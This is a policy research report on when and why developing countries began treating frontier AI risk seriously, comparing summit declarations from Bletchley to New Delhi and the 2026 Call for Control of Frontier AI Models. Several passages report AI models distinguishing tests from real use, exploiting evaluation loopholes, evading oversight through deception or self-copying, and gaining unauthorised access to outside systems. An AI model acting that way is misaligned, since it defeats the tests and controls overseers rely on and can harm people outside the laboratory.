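# When and why developing-country AI policy began to treat frontier risk seriously

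## What frontier risk is, and how developing countries framed AI before 2023

In most developing countries, policy on artificial intelligence (AI) began as a branch of economic policy. Governments wrote strategies about growth, skills, public services and access to technology, and said little about the dangers of the most powerful models. From late 2023, some governments signed international declarations on severe risks from such models, founded institutes to study them or called for limits on their development, while others declined. India, Brazil, Kenya, Indonesia, South Africa, Nigeria and Barbados cover most of the range of responses.

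### Frontier AI and frontier risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. The best-known official definition comes from the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the joint statement of the first international summit on AI safety. In it, 28 countries and the European Union applied the term to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and to some narrower systems with harmful abilities. The boundary therefore moves as models improve. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a study from a Beijing-based international organisation, also defines frontier AI by capability and sets no threshold for size or computing power. Its definition includes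 agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention, and robots that run on frontier models.

Frontier risk is the risk of severe harm from general-purpose AI models, chiefly through large cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and loss of human control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of a scientific assessment that grew out of the Bletchley summit, gives evidence on each. It cites a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose models, though defenders can also use them to find and repair flaws first. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

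Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The closest concrete evidence comes from tests, where models have increasingly distinguished testing from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations. A developer could therefore release a model without noticing a dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time could not yet cause a loss of control, but their evidence stopped before December 2025 and models have advanced considerably since. By September 2026, leaders from Africa, Asia and Latin America were voicing concern at the United Nations after several AI safety breaches, according to *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Dunya News.

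Much of what people call AI risk falls outside this definition. Biased hiring software, privacy breaches and faked videos of politicians do real damage but do not require a frontier model. Bengio and colleagues made a similar distinction in the 2026 edition, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which they had covered a year earlier. Governments often use "AI safety" for both kinds of risk, which makes their statements easy to misread.

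### Which countries count as developing

This report counts a country as developing if the United Nations or the World Bank classes it as such, or if it belongs to the Group of 77, the main coalition of developing states at the UN. The World Bank classifies economies by national income per person, and it set the high-income threshold at $13,935 for the year to June 2026. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are in the upper-middle-income group, and India, Kenya and Nigeria are in the lower-middle-income group. Barbados is in the high-income group (World Bank, 2025), but it still qualifies because it belongs to the Group of 77 and the UN counts it among the small island developing states.

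China calls itself a developing country, but it builds frontier models, and this report is about how governments respond to a technology that others make. Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are harder to place. All three belong to the Group of 77 and appear on the Bletchley list, but they can afford to buy advanced chips, finance their own models and hire people to test them, so they don't face the shortages that shaped AI policy in Brazil or Kenya. Barbados also has a high income per head, but it has fewer than 300,000 people, no notable AI industry and no sovereign wealth fund comparable to those in the Gulf. Leaving out the Gulf states while keeping Barbados is a judgement about capacity, which income figures alone would not support.

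### AI as a means to development

The development framing treats AI mainly as a means to growth, public services, skills and technological independence. India's government think tank, NITI Aayog, took this approach in 2018 with a national strategy under the slogan "AI for All", which prioritised health care, agriculture, education, smart cities and transport. Indonesia's 2020 strategy had similar priorities, including food security and reform of the bureaucracy. Brazil followed in 2021 with a plan for research, training and the use of AI in industry and government. All three governments discussed ethics, particularly privacy and bias, but none organised its plan around severe harm from a general-purpose model.

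Few rich countries had built their strategies around frontier risk before the Bletchley summit in November 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so developing countries' silence on it is weaker evidence than it seems. It is more significant that their earlier framing persisted once frontier risk was on the agenda. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes four groups of risk in the continental strategy that the African Union adopted in July 2024: environmental damage; system-level problems such as bias and weak data protection; structural problems such as unemployment and unequal access; and threats to African values, including disinformation and the loss of indigenous knowledge. Cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control are not among those headings. As late as September 2026, *AI might kill us all but we want it* (Irish Times, 2026) reported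 that developing countries hoped to skip entire stages of technology development.

The most obvious reason is that many poor countries have too few doctors, teachers and agricultural advisers, and AI offers some of their expertise cheaply. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* points to medical screening, weather forecasts for farmers and help with lesson plans as gains already visible. It advises governments to adopt existing tools, adapt them to local languages and conditions, and only later try to advance the technology. Access remains a problem. Okolo and Raji report that 27% of people in low-income countries have internet access, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that fewer than one person in ten uses AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A minister looking at those numbers will tend to think first about how to expand the use of AI, and only then about its excesses.

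Developing countries also had no frontier laboratories of their own to worry about. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the World Bank considers frontier models an unrealistic goal for most developing countries in the near future. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, argues that public debt leaves governments little room for costly industrial policy in AI, though adoption remains within their reach. The lack of a laboratory probably affected attention as well as budgets, because it left governments with no developer to inspect and few local engineers who could describe from experience what the newest models do.

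Regulators were scarce too. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, said in November 2026 that high-income countries had 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries had six (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). None of the seven countries compared here is in the low-income group, so the gap for them is smaller. Few developing countries belonged to the groups that wrote the early rules. UN Geneva (2025) cites a 2024 UN count in which 118 countries belonged to none of the significant international initiatives on AI governance, while another seven, all developed, belonged to every one.

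The last reason is fear of gatekeeping, in which a few states or companies use safety rules to keep others from the technology. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, show why the fear is reasonable. Bengio and colleagues note that these models are especially useful to people with few resources, but that nobody can recall them after release and users can remove their safeguards more easily. A rule against releasing dangerous weights would therefore fall hardest on people who cannot afford an alternative. Even without such a rule, the World Bank finds that the share of notable new models with open access has fallen steadily since 2020.

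Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". Dunya News reports that she also objected to these countries receiving standards they had not helped to write. Two months earlier, delegates in Shanghai had warned that advanced computing could become concentrated in rich economies (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). These statements were all made when international rules for frontier models had become a real possibility, so they better explain why the development framing lasted than where it came from.

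### The "rich-country concern" objection

Critics of the frontier agenda can object to its priority without denying that the risks exist. AI already harms people in developing countries, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) mentions three examples: disinformation campaigns, biometric surveillance and exploitative data labelling (tagging the material from which models learn). These harms are poorly documented, and global policy discussions rarely prioritise them. A ministry with a handful of AI officials cannot study everything. If foreign experts and summit hosts want to talk about engineered pathogens, those officials will have less time to examine a police force's new facial recognition system.

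The World Internet Conference finds that crime, false information and failures of critical systems have already caused tangible harm, while the conditions that could set off a catastrophe are still not well enough understood. The agenda of the first summits also did not obviously suit the countries that were absent. *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, a paper by Podar, Baffour and other young activists for the Paris summit of February 2025, offers three possible reasons why so few developing countries had taken part: hosts had not invited them, they lacked the capacity to contribute, or the agenda passed over their concerns.

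A country that imports AI models also imports their failures. Even a country that has not adopted AI is exposed to cyberattacks, since a criminal in one country can use a model built in a second to attack a hospital in a third. Global Issues quotes Gill as saying before the Bridgetown summit that, although companies may develop models in a couple of places, "the risk can travel anywhere". Exposure through use is also greater than the low adoption figures suggest. According to the World Bank, middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch.

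Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) report in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* that a ransomware attack in 2022 hit more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica and cost the country about 2.4% of a year's output. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment. The case shows how much a small state can lose to hackers, but not how much AI would add to the loss. The paper's estimate that cybercrime cost African countries 10% of GDP, or $4.12 billion, in 2021 is unusable, because the continent's GDP that year exceeded $2 trillion and $4.12 billion is well under 1% of that.

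The second part of the reply is that safety work helps adoption. Wiaterek and colleagues point to M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile payment service, which many people adopted because they trusted its security and the institutions behind it. Podar and colleagues cite research crediting it with lifting 194,000 households out of poverty, but add that it exposed users to new kinds of fraud. Bengio and colleagues also warn that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow adoption. But M-PESA's safeguards dealt with theft and unreliable service, so its example supports strict testing of a medical chatbot far more than testing whether a model can help someone culture a virus.

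The dispute therefore depends on whether work on frontier risk also serves a country's present needs, which varies by risk. A team that protects banks from AI-assisted intrusion will be just as useful against ordinary ransomware, so spending on it diverts little from those needs. Tests for biological misuse have no such everyday value to most ministries. They also require specialists and access to models, and Gill says many countries lack the capacity to test models developed elsewhere. A government could fully accept the reply for cyberattacks and still reasonably leave biological testing to richer partners.

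### Five signs of seriousness

Five signs indicate more reliably than speeches whether a government takes frontier risk seriously: it signs an international statement on the risks, names them in its own documents, creates a body responsible for them, gives that body staff and money, and imposes duties on developers. They are listed roughly in order of the commitment they require, though a country may show a later sign without an earlier one.

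The countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, formally accepted that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and named cybersecurity, biotechnology and problems of control as areas of concern. A signature can overstate a government's concern about these risks, because the declaration creates no duties and a government could have signed only for the passage welcoming "development-orientated approaches". A missing signature can also mislead, because the country may not have been invited.

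Domestic documents are better evidence, because no foreign host drafts them and officials may have to act on them, but their vocabulary can be ambiguous. In his foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, commends model evaluations and thresholds for dangerous capabilities, then ties AI safety for India and the Global South to inclusion and institutional readiness. The foreword could be cited as evidence of concern about frontier risk or of a broader view of safety. Counting speeches is an even cruder measure, because many speakers who raise concerns over AI may have jobs or unequal access in mind. Gill counted 135 leaders who raised such concerns at the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, compared with three in 2017. Bangladesh's foreign minister counted 128 delegations, compared with five delegations four years earlier.

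A responsible body, such as an AI safety institute, shows that someone is assigned to follow the subject after the summit ends. These institutes study or test advanced models for dangerous behaviour, usually without power to regulate. An institute's research programme and published tests matter more than its name, because it may work only on bias or deepfakes, which can be valuable but does not address frontier risk.

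Working bodies differ from those that have only been announced in having staff and money. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries on public information up to August 2026 and found a gap between announced and working bodies nearly everywhere. More than half of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for coordination between agencies and dedicated regulation. Fewer than 40% had such arrangements for red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and related testing and safety audits, and only about a fifth had them for controlling how developers and users deploy models. Thirteen of the 24 were high-income countries and just three came from the two lowest income groups, so the averages reflect rich states more than poor ones. Budgets can also be misleading. A large national AI programme may spend nearly all its money on chips and training courses, and a foreign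 donor may be paying the salaries at a small institute.

Duties on developers, such as compulsory tests or incident reports for serious failures, are the most demanding sign of seriousness about frontier risk, because a government that imposes them risks a quarrel with powerful companies and perhaps the loss of their products. But a law may bind only the local firms that use a model, not the company that made it. Legislators may also copy clauses from the European Union, whose rules, as Okolo and Raji describe, spread to countries with different needs and less capacity to enforce them. The World Bank warns of rules that "govern on paper without providing safeguards in practice". And where no frontier developer operates, a parliament can vote for strict duties without upsetting any domestic employer.

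### Three candidate explanations

The diplomatic explanation is that governments took up frontier risk to gain a seat, status or partners. The epistemic diffusion explanation is that they did so because beliefs spread through experts, reports and professional networks. The material stakes explanation is that they were responding to what their own countries stood to lose, such as the security of their banks, jobs or access to foreign models.

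## The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi, 2023 to February 2026

A signature on an international statement is easier to date than the other four signs of seriousness. Governments had four main chances to sign one between November 2023 and February 2026, at the AI summits in Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. None of the four texts was legally binding, so they differ mainly in subject. The first two cover severe risks from frontier models at length. The Paris and New Delhi texts are mostly about access, skills, energy and growth, and many more developing countries signed them.

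### Bletchley, November 2023

The British government called the first summit, at Bletchley, specifically to discuss frontier models. The Bletchley Declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", the strongest wording in any of the four summit texts. It attributed the danger to deliberate misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning models that act against the wishes of the people in charge of them. It called research on these risks "especially urgent" because the capabilities behind them were "not fully understood".

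Four of the Bletchley Declaration's ten paragraphs are mainly about frontier models, and another includes a promise to "intensify and sustain" cooperation on their risks. One paragraph covers bias, privacy and other harms of everyday systems. Development gets less space, with one sentence on the digital divide and help for poorer countries, and passing references to health, food security and the UN's development goals.

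The UK government's list of the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration includes eight developing members of the Group of 77: Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. That count excludes China, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which also signed. The list also includes Türkiye and Ukraine, middle-income countries outside the group, but not South Africa, Mexico or Barbados.

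All 28 countries that attended the Bletchley summit signed its declaration, according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), a paper on how the summits choose their participants. South Africa's absence from the list of signatories therefore shows only that it did not attend. It may have declined an invitation or never received one.

On the second day, a smaller group met, made up of ten AI companies and the leaders of ten countries and the European Union (UK government, *Safety Testing*, 2023). Apart from Singapore, the countries were all rich industrial democracies such as Japan, Canada and Germany. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) describe the outcome as an agreement that states would test new models before companies deployed them. Brazil, India and Kenya had accepted the day before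 that these models might cause a catastrophe, but they had no part in the agreement on testing. That arrangement could lend some support to existing fears of gatekeeping.

### Seoul, May 2024

Governments issued two main texts in Seoul. The leaders of the ten countries and the EU that had discussed testing at Bletchley issued the *Seoul Declaration* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024), which is the text to compare with Bletchley. Singh and colleagues' table of the four summits uses the leaders' declaration instead and so lists India as a notable omission, but India signed the ministerial statement, along with Chile, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda.

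Brazil did not sign the statement. Its name is missing from the text and from the list of signatories in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release from the last day of the summit. The release mentions that China, also missing from the list, took part in the discussions in person, but it does not mention Brazil. According to *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, the same 28 participants attended Bletchley and Seoul, which would mean that Brazil attended the Seoul summit but did not sign. That account cannot be quite right, because Mexico and New Zealand signed in Seoul and had not been at Bletchley. Brazil's reason for not signing remains unclear.

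The ministers replaced "catastrophic" with "severe", but described the risks far more precisely. A severe risk could come from a model able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. It could also come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for instance by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify thresholds above which such risks would be severe unless reduced, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit in France. They also noted the interim version of the scientific report that Bengio and colleagues later continued, and resolved to support future editions.

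Part of the Seoul text applies directly to countries that import their models. Ministers recognised that they had a role in managing the risks of frontier models "commercially or publicly available" in their own jurisdictions, which covers models used in Kenya and Indonesia as well as Britain. They limited the promotion of outside evaluations to models developed on their own territory. Of the texts in the series, Seoul's comes closest to giving governments guidance on frontier models developed abroad.

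The ministers did not list large cyberattacks as an example of severe risk, although the Bletchley signatories had named cybersecurity as a special concern. This omission made the agenda less relevant to developing countries' present needs.

The Seoul ministerial statement gave more space to access and inclusion than the Bletchley text had, while also being more exact about severe risk. Of the statement's 13 body paragraphs, six cover safety, four innovation and three inclusivity. The ministers wrote about energy-saving chips, digital literacy and joint research with developing countries, and asked for tests that account for cultural and linguistic diversity.

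### Paris, February 2025

The third summit broke with that approach. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a different document from the Paris Call of November 2026, does not contain the words "frontier", "severe" or "catastrophic". In its only specific reference to the earlier agenda, the participants commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They did not mention the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then, or the scientific report whose final version those ministers had awaited.

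The only risk that the Paris participants promised to keep addressing was the risk "to information integrity", which mostly means disinformation. Disinformation is a serious problem in many developing countries, but it is not a frontier risk. The word "safe" remained in general phrases about "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which did not specify the dangers.

Most of the statement is about who benefits from AI. Wider access comes first in a list of six priorities, followed by openness and trust, innovation without market concentration, work, sustainability and international cooperation. The participants acknowledged the African Union's AI strategy and promised to help developing countries build capacity. Nine countries, including five developing ones (Chile, India, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria), also founded a platform to fund and support AI in the public interest. At Bletchley, by comparison,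 developing countries had been absent from the meeting on practical testing work.

The list of signatories from the AI Action Summit (2025), as published by the Canadian prime minister's office, contains 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. South Africa, Cambodia, Djibouti, Morocco, Senegal, Thailand and Uruguay signed for the first time, and Brazil returned. The Philippines dropped out after signing twice, and Barbados was again absent.

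The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the statement, for nearly opposite reasons. Singh and colleagues report that the British government found it unclear on global governance and too weak on national security. The American decision followed a speech in which Vice-President JD Vance called for more attention to AI's opportunities and warned that European regulation could hold back innovation. The objection from Britain, which had started the summit series, concerned something close to frontier risk, but Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa all signed.

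### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the first summit of the series to be held in the Global South, and wanted the process to reflect the priorities of poorer countries. The resulting declaration was the broadest of the series and contained the least about danger. The official text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) does not include the words "safety", "frontier", "harm" or "risk". The nearest passage is under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", where the participants wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They recognised the importance of secure systems, voluntary measures by industry, technical solutions and policies that enable innovation, but did not state what the security aspects were or who might suffer if they were neglected.

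Security is one of seven themes in the declaration, alongside access to AI resources, economic growth, science, social empowerment, skills and energy efficiency. Under each, the participants mostly took note of a voluntary product, such as a charter on wider access to AI or a collection of examples that other countries could copy. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Singh and colleagues report that 25 countries and organisations endorsed the access charter, so most of the governments that took note of it did not endorse it.

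According to Singh and colleagues, a preparatory working group on "Safe and Trusted AI" proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared store of resources for testing and evaluating models in the Global South. The declaration includes a "Trusted AI Commons" with a similar purpose, which appears to be the same project renamed. At the summit, 15 research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere launched a network for safety research suited to developing countries, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026). A British minister also wrote in his foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues that he looked forward to its presentation in New Delhi. The declaration does not mention that report, so it probably understates how much people at the summit discussed safety.

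The current official list of signatories has 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency, the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Brazil, India, Indonesia and Kenya signed, as did the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. Nigeria, which had signed at the three previous summits, is not on the list, and neither is South Africa, which had signed only in Paris. Barbados has not signed at any of the four summits. The list includes no explanations, and neither Nigeria's absence nor South Africa's has an obvious link to the wording on security.

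The United States signed the declaration even though Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI" (Aletihad, 2026). Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) infers from the endorsement that Washington may accept cooperation if it is voluntary and nonbinding. Critics considered the declaration too generic to protect the public, according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026).

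### The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced a separate agreement between companies, the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, on 19 February. The word "frontier" makes it sound like a continuation of the earlier safety agenda. Singh and colleagues count 13 companies. The Asia Group lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI from abroad, and BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket from India. "Frontier" describes some of them only loosely. Sarvam AI, for example, introduced a model at the summit designed around 22 Indian languages, which is useful but does not in itself put the company at the frontier.

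One of the companies' two voluntary pledges commits them to measure how people use AI across the economy and to publish the results in anonymous, aggregated form by the next summit, due in Geneva in 2027. The Indian news agency IANS reports in *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* that the pledge is meant to give policymakers evidence on jobs, skills, productivity and economic change. A labour ministry could use that evidence to decide which workers to retrain. The Asia Group expects the companies to report their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary scheme that began with the Group of Seven.

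The other pledge is to test models in more languages and cultural settings. Kumar (2026), in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework*, describes a plan for flexible tools and benchmarks to measure how well models work in underrepresented languages. Vaishnaw considered this especially important for the Global South. If a health chatbot is reliable in English but makes dangerous mistakes in Hausa or Bhojpuri, buyers in rich countries may never notice.

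Neither pledge addresses frontier risk. Usage data might expose some misuse, but aggregated figures on jobs and productivity are poorly suited to finding it. Multilingual testing is more relevant, because a company could test whether its model refuses to help with a weapon when asked in Swahili. The Seoul ministers had included linguistic diversity in their paragraph on safety testing for that kind of reason. In the published descriptions of the New Delhi pledge, however, the aim is to make models accurate and useful in more places.

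In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* of the AI Seoul Summit (2024), 16 companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia agreed to set thresholds for severe risks and explain how they would keep their models below them. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard was sufficient. This promise, like the New Delhi pledges, was voluntary, and governments had no means to enforce it. But keeping it might require a company to give up a product, whereas keeping the New Delhi pledges involves publishing statistics and running more tests.

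### Longer lists and weaker language

The table shows the signatures and whether the word "frontier" occurs in the body of each text. Singh and colleagues count references to "AI safety" and find 15 for Bletchley, 14 for Seoul, six for Paris and none for New Delhi, but their Seoul figure comes from the leaders' declaration. Their totals also seem to include every "safe" and "safety", since the exact phrase occurs only twice in the Paris statement. The developing-country row covers members of the Group of 77, excluding China, Singapore and the Gulf states.

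| | Bletchley, Nov 2023 | Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Paris, Feb 2025 | New Delhi, Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brazil | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kenya | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Indonesia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Africa | No | No | Yes | No |
| Nigeria | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Barbados | No | No | No | No |
| Chile | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rwanda | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
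| Philippines | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mexico | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| All countries | 28 | 27 | 58 | 90 |
| Developing countries in the Group of 77 | 8 | 7 | 14 | 37 |
| Text contains the word "frontier" | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Across the summits, the number of developing-country signatories grew as the language on frontier risk weakened. Including middle-income countries outside the Group of 77, such as Mexico, Türkiye and Ukraine, gives totals of 10, 10, 19 and 45, which show the same pattern. These counts alone do not establish that developing countries stayed away because the subject was catastrophe and came because it changed to development.

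The details don't support that well. Seven of the eight developing countries on the Bletchley list signed again in Seoul, where the text on severe risk was longer and more specific, so strong language evidently did not deter them. Brazil is the only possible exception, and a weak one without a stated reason. The largest increase came between Paris and New Delhi, when developing-country signatories rose from 14 to 37. The word "frontier" had already gone from the text by then, so its removal cannot explain the increase.

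Wider participation is a better explanation. All 28 countries at Bletchley signed. Participants from more than 100 countries came to Paris, and Singh and colleagues report delegations from a similar number in New Delhi. The subject had therefore changed by the time many governments had their first real opportunity to sign. The Asia Group suggests that India lowered the barriers by choosing nonbinding frameworks over prescriptive rules. That may have reassured some governments, but the three earlier texts were nonbinding too.

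India also worked to increase the number of signatories. The government expected to release the declaration on Friday 20 February but waited another day to collect more signatures, Aletihad reported. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a total of 88 countries and organisations on 21 February and 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined. One more has since joined, bringing the total to 92. The delay shows that India valued the length of the list itself, which fits the diplomatic explanation, at least for the host.

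Britain and the United States also moved away from the vocabulary of safety. Within days of the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the United States turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Singh and colleagues read both changes as part of a wider shift towards national security and, in the American case, innovation. The US government also refused to sign the Paris statement, and its delegation in New Delhi rejected global governance of AI outright. A host that wanted the American signature had good reason to leave out anything resembling a call for international controls, whatever India or Kenya might have preferred. It is unclear from the public record whether American objections or developing countries' own preferences mattered more.

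### What a signature can date

By signing the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria formally accepted that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. All except Brazil also signed a more detailed account of severe risk in May 2024. These five governments therefore adopted this position at the same time as most rich countries, and before the events of 2026.

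South Africa's summit record begins in February 2025, with a text that omits frontier risk, and Barbados has no record. The summit declarations therefore don't show when either country first took frontier risk seriously, and their later positions have to be dated from other evidence.

A country's signature on a summit declaration is weak evidence that it helped write the text. On 10 February 2026, nine days before the main day of the New Delhi summit, EU officials circulated a revised draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). Its paragraph on security is word for word the one that governments later endorsed, so any bargaining over that paragraph had ended by then. The rest differs from the final version only in minor language corrections. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined after the summit, when they could no longer change the text. New Zealand did the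 same with the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, almost a year after the meeting.

A signature is also poor evidence of what a government believes. Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Rwanda signed all four texts, although the Bletchley signatories considered it urgent to understand a possible catastrophe and the New Delhi signatories did not mention risk. A government could hold both positions sincerely if it thought the summits dealt with different parts of one subject. It could also have signed each time because its partners did, or because an official was present and signing required nothing further. The New Delhi summit offered other reasons to take part. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported the summit alongside $200 billion in investment.

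A country's absence from the signatories is just as ambiguous. In Paris, Britain declined to sign partly because it found the statement too weak on security, while the United States was more worried about excessive regulation, but the list of signatories doesn't show this difference. Barbados signed nothing at any of the four summits, yet a summit devoted to AI safety was held in its capital in 2026.

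## The appeals for control of frontier models in autumn 2026

The declaration governments endorsed in New Delhi in February 2026 did not contain the word "risk". Seven months later, leaders from 20 countries called for compulsory tests of frontier models, and the UN Security Council held a meeting on AI and international security. A second appeal followed in Paris in November, this time with AI companies among the signatories. Very few developing countries joined either appeal at the start, although many more spoke about AI at the UN that autumn.

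### What prompted the appeals

Since February, models under test had gained unauthorised access to systems outside the laboratory. The heads of leading laboratories had also called for deliberately slowing gains in capability at the frontier so that safety work could keep up, an idea usually called pacing.

In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the leaders wrote that capable systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards" and "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". They added that leading scientists and executives had warned that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks.

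The incidents made it harder to treat loss of control as a purely theoretical problem. Most of the earlier evidence came from tests in which models misbehaved in artificial settings. A model that enters someone else's computer system affects people who never agreed to the test and may live in a country with no AI industry. But the leaders wrote only one sentence about the incidents and described no damage, so their text is better evidence of their alarm than of the incidents' severity.

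The executives' warnings were more credible because their companies seemed to be arguing against their own commercial interest by asking for slower progress. But a minister in a country without a frontier laboratory could also suspect that the leading companies would write the rules and keep their advantage.

Every government had access to news of both developments. The developments help explain why the appeals came in autumn 2026, but not why Kenya signed the first and Indonesia did not.

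### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call on 21 September, as the UN General Assembly's high-level week began in New York. At fewer than 300 words, it is shorter than any of the four summit texts. It makes three demands, each addressed to a different group.

- **Companies** should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks.
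- **Governments and regional organisations** should work out common standards together and tell one another about serious safety incidents. Countries in every region should be able to draw on scientific capacity, expertise and evaluations they can trust.
- **UN member states** should build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

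The word "mandatory" is weaker here than it looks, because it appears in a request to companies and no signatory promised a law requiring them to test. By the five signs of seriousness, the Call therefore counts as a signature, not a duty on developers. The leaders were also cautious about the new institution, asking UN members only to "explore" it.

None of the three demands is for slower development. The passage on capability thresholds comes closest, but crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting of states, with no obligation to stop development. The ministers in Seoul had hoped to propose thresholds by early 2025. The Call's signatories returned to the idea but did not suggest where to set them. Campaigners wanted more. The Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from AI, responded to the leaders' appeals at the UN three days after the launch. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*,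 welcomed the calls for pacing, coordination and capacity-building, but wrote that the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

Developing countries had no part in the testing agreement reached at Bletchley, but the Call offered them a role. The UN's members would create any new institution, and access to trusted evaluation would extend to every region, so a ministry that cannot test a foreign model itself could rely on results from someone who can. The leaders also wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits. These passages address the fear of gatekeeping, but the leaders offered no money and did not say who would provide the expertise.

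### Who signed

At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries supported the Call, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The 22 include both the president and the prime minister of Finland, and Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. Most of the others lead European countries, but the leaders of Canada and Australia are also on the list.

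William Ruto of Kenya and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa were the only leaders from developing countries to sign, counted as in the summit table. Singapore, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, which that count excludes, also signed. The total rises to five if it includes the signatories from middle-income countries outside the Group of 77, who were Presidents Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan and Maia Sandu of Moldova, and Türkiye's foreign minister, Hakan Fidan.

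India, Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and Barbados were not on the list. Of the eight developing members of the Group of 77 that had signed the Bletchley Declaration, only Kenya signed the Call at its launch. South Africa also signed, but unlike Kenya it had signed neither of the two summit texts that dealt with frontier risk. Its signature shows that by 21 September 2026 its president had publicly accepted that frontier models pose serious risks to safety and security.

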